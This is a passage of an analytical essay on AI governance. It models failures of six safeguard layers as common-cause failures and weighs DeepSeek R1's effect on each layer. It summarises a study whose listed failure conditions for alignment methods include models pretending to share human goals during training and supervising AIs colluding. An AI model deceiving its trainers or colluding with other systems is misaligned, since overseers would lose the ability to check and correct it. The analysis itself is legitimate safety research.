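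A bigger problem is that the five layers don't all guard against the same dangers. Chip controls, for example, do nothing to stop an American company's own model from helping a terrorist. Only safety work and control over access guard against that directly, backed by legal thresholds that require the company to do the work. For most dangers, the number of real backups is closer to two or three than to five. With two layers, a β of 20% raises the chance of joint failure from 0.01 to 0.026, a factor of 2.6 rather than the 2,000 calculated for five layers. The larger factor comes mostly from assuming five independent backups. But the absolute risk is higher with two layers, with or without a common cause.

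Unlike pipe fittings, people also respond to failures. Officials may tighten one rule when another looks weak, and no value of β can represent that.

### Dung and Mai's table

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai apply the same idea to alignment methods, which are techniques for making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. They start from ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the methods add no protection.

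Dung and Mai then examined seven real methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail:

- developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in its training to pretend that it shares people's goals
- AI systems that are supposed to check one another collude
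- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- a model that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Method | How it is supposed to work | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
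| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains things and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
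| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 | 0 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training may fail under the same six conditions, so a developer who uses both may get little more protection than from one. Human feedback shares five of the six. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous behaviour in new situations, so together they would cover nearly all the conditions. It is unknown whether anyone can combine them, since Dung and Mai had found no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model.

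This is why they argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its failures are unrelated to those of the others. Two methods that each fail 15% of the time, independently, both fail in 2.3% of cases. Two more reliable methods that each fail 10% of the time, with 20% of those failures coming from a shared cause (a β of 20%), both fail in 2.6% of cases.

The entries in the table are judgements, as Dung and Mai stress, and some are shaky. In the text, they write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists neither as a problem for the method. A count of conditions also doesn't account for how likely each one is.

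The safety tax connects this analysis with R1. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share the fewest weaknesses with other methods, but they have the highest safety tax. Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to avoid them because they fear falling behind, and a close rival strengthens that fear. Competition could therefore keep developers on low-tax methods that fail together, even if it made no single method worse. There is no evidence that R1 had this effect, and developers were already using the low-tax methods.

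### The six layers after R1

A similar table for the six safeguard layers needs separate columns for belief, policy and function. A change's link to R1 counts as strong if the people responsible for the change cited R1 or if it follows directly from the release. The link is moderate if the timing and arguments fit, and weak if something else is enough to explain the change.

| Layer | Assumption | Belief | Policy | Function | Direction | Link to R1 |
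|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | China is far enough behind to allow a pause | Estimates fell by a year or more | No rule to change | Shorter for part of 2025 | Weaker, then recovered | Strong |
| Export controls | Good AI needs many advanced chips | Useless to critics, too loose to supporters | H20 sales halted, then resumed | No clear change due to R1 | Tighter, then looser | Moderate for the halt, otherwise weak |
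| Compute thresholds | Training compute tracks capability | European Commission doubted its own figure | Figure unchanged | Same blind spot | No change | Strong for belief only |
| Resistance to a race | People can propose waiting | Race talk gained a vivid example | Deregulation already under way | Caution probably harder to defend | Weaker | Moderate |
| Safety work | A few cooperative developers make the dangerous models | More developers to watch | Tests of foreign models, OpenAI's clause on rivals | More testing, weaker promises | Both | Moderate |
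| Control over model access | The best models stay on company servers | Alarm and enthusiasm | Bans on the app, open American models | Lost for models like R1 | Weaker | Strong |

People changed their beliefs about most of the layers within two weeks and about all of them within months, but how well the layers worked changed much less. R1 clearly and permanently weakened only control over model access, though it probably weakened resistance to a race too. Beliefs about the layers therefore changed together, but there were perhaps only two actual failures, both partial.

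Even the loss of control over access had little immediate effect on what most customers used. Taboga estimates that the closed models of the four leading American laboratories still had 62% of the traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter a year after R1, only two percentage points less than in the week of its release. But these figures describe ordinary customers, whereas someone who wants a model without safeguards needs only one copy and could have obtained it on 20 January 2025.

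### A shared premise about computing power

The simplest way for one event to hit several layers is to refute an assumption they share. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the boldest claim of this kind. It says that R1 invalidated, within a single news cycle, the assumption that frontier AI required "massive, US-controlled compute infrastructure".

R1 showed that one training run could be much smaller than many people thought, but it did not show that a laboratory could reach the frontier without a large supply of chips.

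The layers also depend on computing power in different ways. If everyone learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3 × 10^24 and drops below the EU's threshold, so the threshold fails for that model. But a Chinese laboratory with a quarter of its American rival's chips still has a quarter of them. If the chip controls are meant to keep China behind, they work about as well as before. If they are meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of China, they fail in the same way as the threshold, only later if China starts with plenty of chips to spare.

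Safety work and control over access relied less directly on the premise. If only a few rich companies can train a leading model, testers have few laboratories to visit, and few developers can give such a model away. R1 added one company to each group. Resistance to a race depended on the premise least, since the US–China commission was calling for a race while most people still believed that good AI was enormously expensive.

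The premise links compute thresholds and export controls fairly closely and the other layers loosely. A model in which the common cause disables every layer exaggerates how closely they are linked.

### The same people and the same attention

Layers can also fail together because the same people control them. One American administration decides on chip exports, federal safety rules, the work of the testing institute and the tone of relations with China. If it adopts a new view of AI, all four can change in the same month, even if they share no technical weakness.

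Influence was similarly concentrated in Congress, where Representative John Moolenaar's view of DeepSeek mattered for at least two layers of safeguards. He raised security concerns about DeepSeek in the week of the crash, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. In April 2025, he and the senior Democrat on his committee wrote to Nvidia that DeepSeek's success suggested that "loopholes or indirect channels may still exist" in the chip controls, as Mondaq reports. In November 2026, he was one of the two chairmen who wanted Chinese open models out of federal contract work.

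Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the administration and lawmakers were "laser-focused on maintaining US leadership". This focus could plausibly crowd out other work, because committees have limited time for hearings, and a hearing on China can take the place of one on testing. But it is hard to show that DeepSeek displaced any particular safety measure.

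The clearest sign of a link through people is a single argument that one person used against several layers. Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee on 8 April that R1 had realised his worst fears. He then argued that

- export controls would not bottle up Chinese AI
- Congress should override or suspend the almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals then pending
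- the government should embrace open-source AI.

He had also written two months earlier, in an essay he attached to his testimony, that AI safety treaties would constrain Western countries while China raced ahead, which brings the total to four layers.

Thierer is also one of the few people with a dated record of what he believed beforehand. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about a Chinese surprise. R1 evidently changed his mind about the American lead, but it is less clear whether it changed his view of policy, since he wanted to repeat the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s.

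### Opposite demands from the same evidence

Several other experts at the same hearing drew the opposite conclusion about chips and advised the government to keep imposing new restrictions, CyberScoop reports. Allen, of CSIS, asked where China's industry would be if American policy had been different, which is the right question for anyone who thinks R1 proved the controls useless. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University opposed the whole contest, telling the subcommittee that nobody benefits from "engaging in the Cold War on this", according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

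R1 thus gave people reasons to tighten chip rules and to loosen safety rules, both based on the claim that China was close behind. The government did both for a while. It had repealed Biden's safety order in January, and in April it began to require licences for H20 sales to China, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU.

Even the political meaning of R1 was disputed. Ten days after the release, the law firm Mintz wrote that DeepSeek's success called Trump's hands-off approach to AI into question (*DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, 2025). But when Trump was asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2025).

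Engineers call two components negatively dependent when the failure of one makes the failure of the other less likely. If officials tightened chip controls every time they loosened safety rules, the two layers would be weak at the same time less often than if they were independent. That would help if each layer could substitute for the other, but chip controls don't make an American model any safer. The pattern also didn't last, since the government loosened the chip controls again within months.

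### Layers that rely on other layers

Some layers support others, as export controls support the American lead, so the failure of one can cause others to fail in a cascade. Most engineering definitions of a common-cause failure require a single shared cause, and the strictest definition Rausand and Lundteigen list explicitly excludes cascades.

A cascade can be just as damaging. Suppose export controls and the American lead each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of cases. If the lead has a 50% chance of failing when the controls fail, both fail in 5% of cases.

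In a cascade, fixing the first layer protects the second, so better chip controls would also help preserve the lead. When layers fail from a common cause, fixing one leaves the others exposed. For example, stricter chip rules would not have brought V3 above the EU's threshold, and a lower threshold would not have recalled R1's weights.

The best candidate for a cascade began with the government's delay in banning the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. R1 came late in this sequence, so it can't have caused it.

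People disagree about whether some layers support each other. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 on the argument that the United States and China could set up a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead. If that is right, losing the lead would also weaken resistance to a race. Goldstein and Salib had argued that a truce becomes more attractive when neither country is far ahead, in which case losing the lead could strengthen resistance. China was a few months behind during the talks of late 2026, which fits either view.

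If Kyle Chan is right that chip controls encourage Chinese laboratories to publish their model weights, then even effective chip controls can also weaken another safeguard, control over access to models.

### Seven developments in one essay

The best evidence that people revised their views of several safeguards at once is Lintz's essay *The Game Board has been Flipped*, posted the day after Nvidia's shares fell. He thought recent events had made many plans for governing AI obsolete, and he became more doubtful about the American lead, compute-based controls, work with European regulators and strict national safety laws.

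But DeepSeek is only one of the seven developments he lists. The others are

- expectations that human-level AI would arrive sooner
- Trump's presidency
- reasoning models that improve when they compute for longer, which OpenAI had introduced with o1
- Stargate and other spending on data centres
- companies' growing use of their best models internally, before or instead of releasing them
- the absence of catastrophic risk from mainstream discussion of AI.

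Lintz ties some of his revisions to particular developments. He attributes the smaller American lead to DeepSeek, and his doubts about European regulators and a national version of California's SB 1047 to Trump's election. On compute, he calls DeepSeek a "small update" and still considers compute a very important lever. The essay also responds to six other developments, so it does not show that R1 by itself overturned AI strategy.

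Lintz thought that public access to a model like R1 made warning shots (smaller incidents that alarm people into acting before a catastrophe) more likely, while secret use of the best models inside companies made them less likely.

*AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* has the same mixture. It told readers to drop any strategy that relied on denying China enough computing power, based on DeepSeek's models. Its advice to drop strategies that relied on avoiding an arms race had little to do with R1 and came from two investment announcements, Stargate and a Bank of China plan to put 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into AI over five years.

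The two essays agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent evidence. Both writers were addressing the same small community of AI safety researchers in the same week and had probably read many of the same things.

### The change of government

Trump's return to office explains much of what happened to American policy in 2025, even without R1. That is still consistent with the safeguards failing together, because the change of government affected several of them at once, and in January 2025 it was a more powerful common cause than R1. It ended the only federal compute threshold, the duty to report safety tests, and the previous government's cautious tone, and it put new people in charge of chip exports.

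The election weakens the claim that cheap Chinese AI caused these changes. Dates can separate the two causes in a few cases, such as the repeal of Biden's order. The Washington Examiner reports that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive had arranged their 31 January meeting weeks earlier, although it looked like a response to the crash. Dates can't settle the cause of later decisions such as the H20 halt, because by then officials had both a new president and a new worry about China.

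Comparing countries is more useful. The European Commission questioned its compute threshold and Britain ordered tests of models from any country, both without a change of government at the time. These responses are the clearest signs that R1 itself influenced officials, and neither simply weakened a safeguard.

### Trends already under way

People may also have blamed R1 for slow changes that would have happened anyway. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted as American chip controls expanded from 2022 to 2024. The Internet Governance Project says R1 did not surprise people who followed the field.

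A reader commenting on Lintz's essay estimates that V3 used computing power about 15 times as efficiently as GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 4 times as efficiently. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei believed, V3 was roughly on trend, and other developers would have found most of its improvements within a few years. The timing suggests V3 was somewhat ahead of that trend, because going from 4 times to 16 times would take a full year and V3 came out only a little more than half a year after Sonnet. But Sonnet's figure is a minimum, so V3 may still have been close to the trend.

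If so, R1 mostly made the trouble come sooner. It should be compared with a world where somebody else publishes a cheap reasoning model six or twelve months later, and the thresholds and the testers' short list look just as outdated. Those extra months could be valuable, but here they would have been worth little because nobody had a plan for using them.

The trend explains the sudden change in beliefs badly. Efficiency had improved for years, and most investors and officials took notice in one week.

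### An overreaction by investors

Another possibility is that investors were wrong and everyone else took their panic for information. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* makes a similar point in an author comment, which calls the fall in Nvidia's shares a series of mistakes about how AI capabilities work and not very relevant to safety.

The cost comparisons that people relied on were inflated. Taboga cites the Stanford AI Index, which put the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million, 30 times the $5.576 million for V3. But Llama used only 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3, so anyone who compared the dollar figures would have overestimated DeepSeek's efficiency by a factor of nearly three.

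Nvidia's later growth suggests that the fear of falling demand was wrong. Share prices can't show how large the mistake was, because they don't isolate R1's effect.

If investors overreacted, that would explain much of the change in belief about export controls, since the idea that chips no longer mattered came from them. But anyone could download R1's weights whatever the stock market did, so an overreaction can't explain the loss of control over them. And a mistaken belief can still do damage if officials act on it before learning that it's wrong.

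### A sample of two

If the six layers were independent and each had a 10% chance of weakening in any given year, at least two would weaken in 11% of years. If each had a 30% chance, which doesn't seem excessive for a year with a new president, at least two would weaken in 58% of years. The weakening of two layers in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of a common cause. Specific links between the layers are stronger evidence. For example, a threshold and a chip rule both rely on computing power, and one witness used R1 to argue against four layers.

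K3 adds a second case, but two cases can't rule out much. Even if half of all such shocks disabled every layer, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two shocks would do so. The cases also weren't chosen at random, since people study R1 and K3 because they caused an uproar. V3 contained most of the same engineering as R1 but caused no uproar at Christmas 2024, and neither did Google's cheap reasoning model that month. A fair sample would include releases like those.

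Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists and records of real failures. The nuclear industry has many similar pumps and valves whose failures it can track, and in 1994 it began an international project to pool its data on common-cause failures. AI policy has no comparable records, and each country has only one export-control system, which changes every year or so. For now, any value of β for these safeguards, including the 20% in the example, is a guess.
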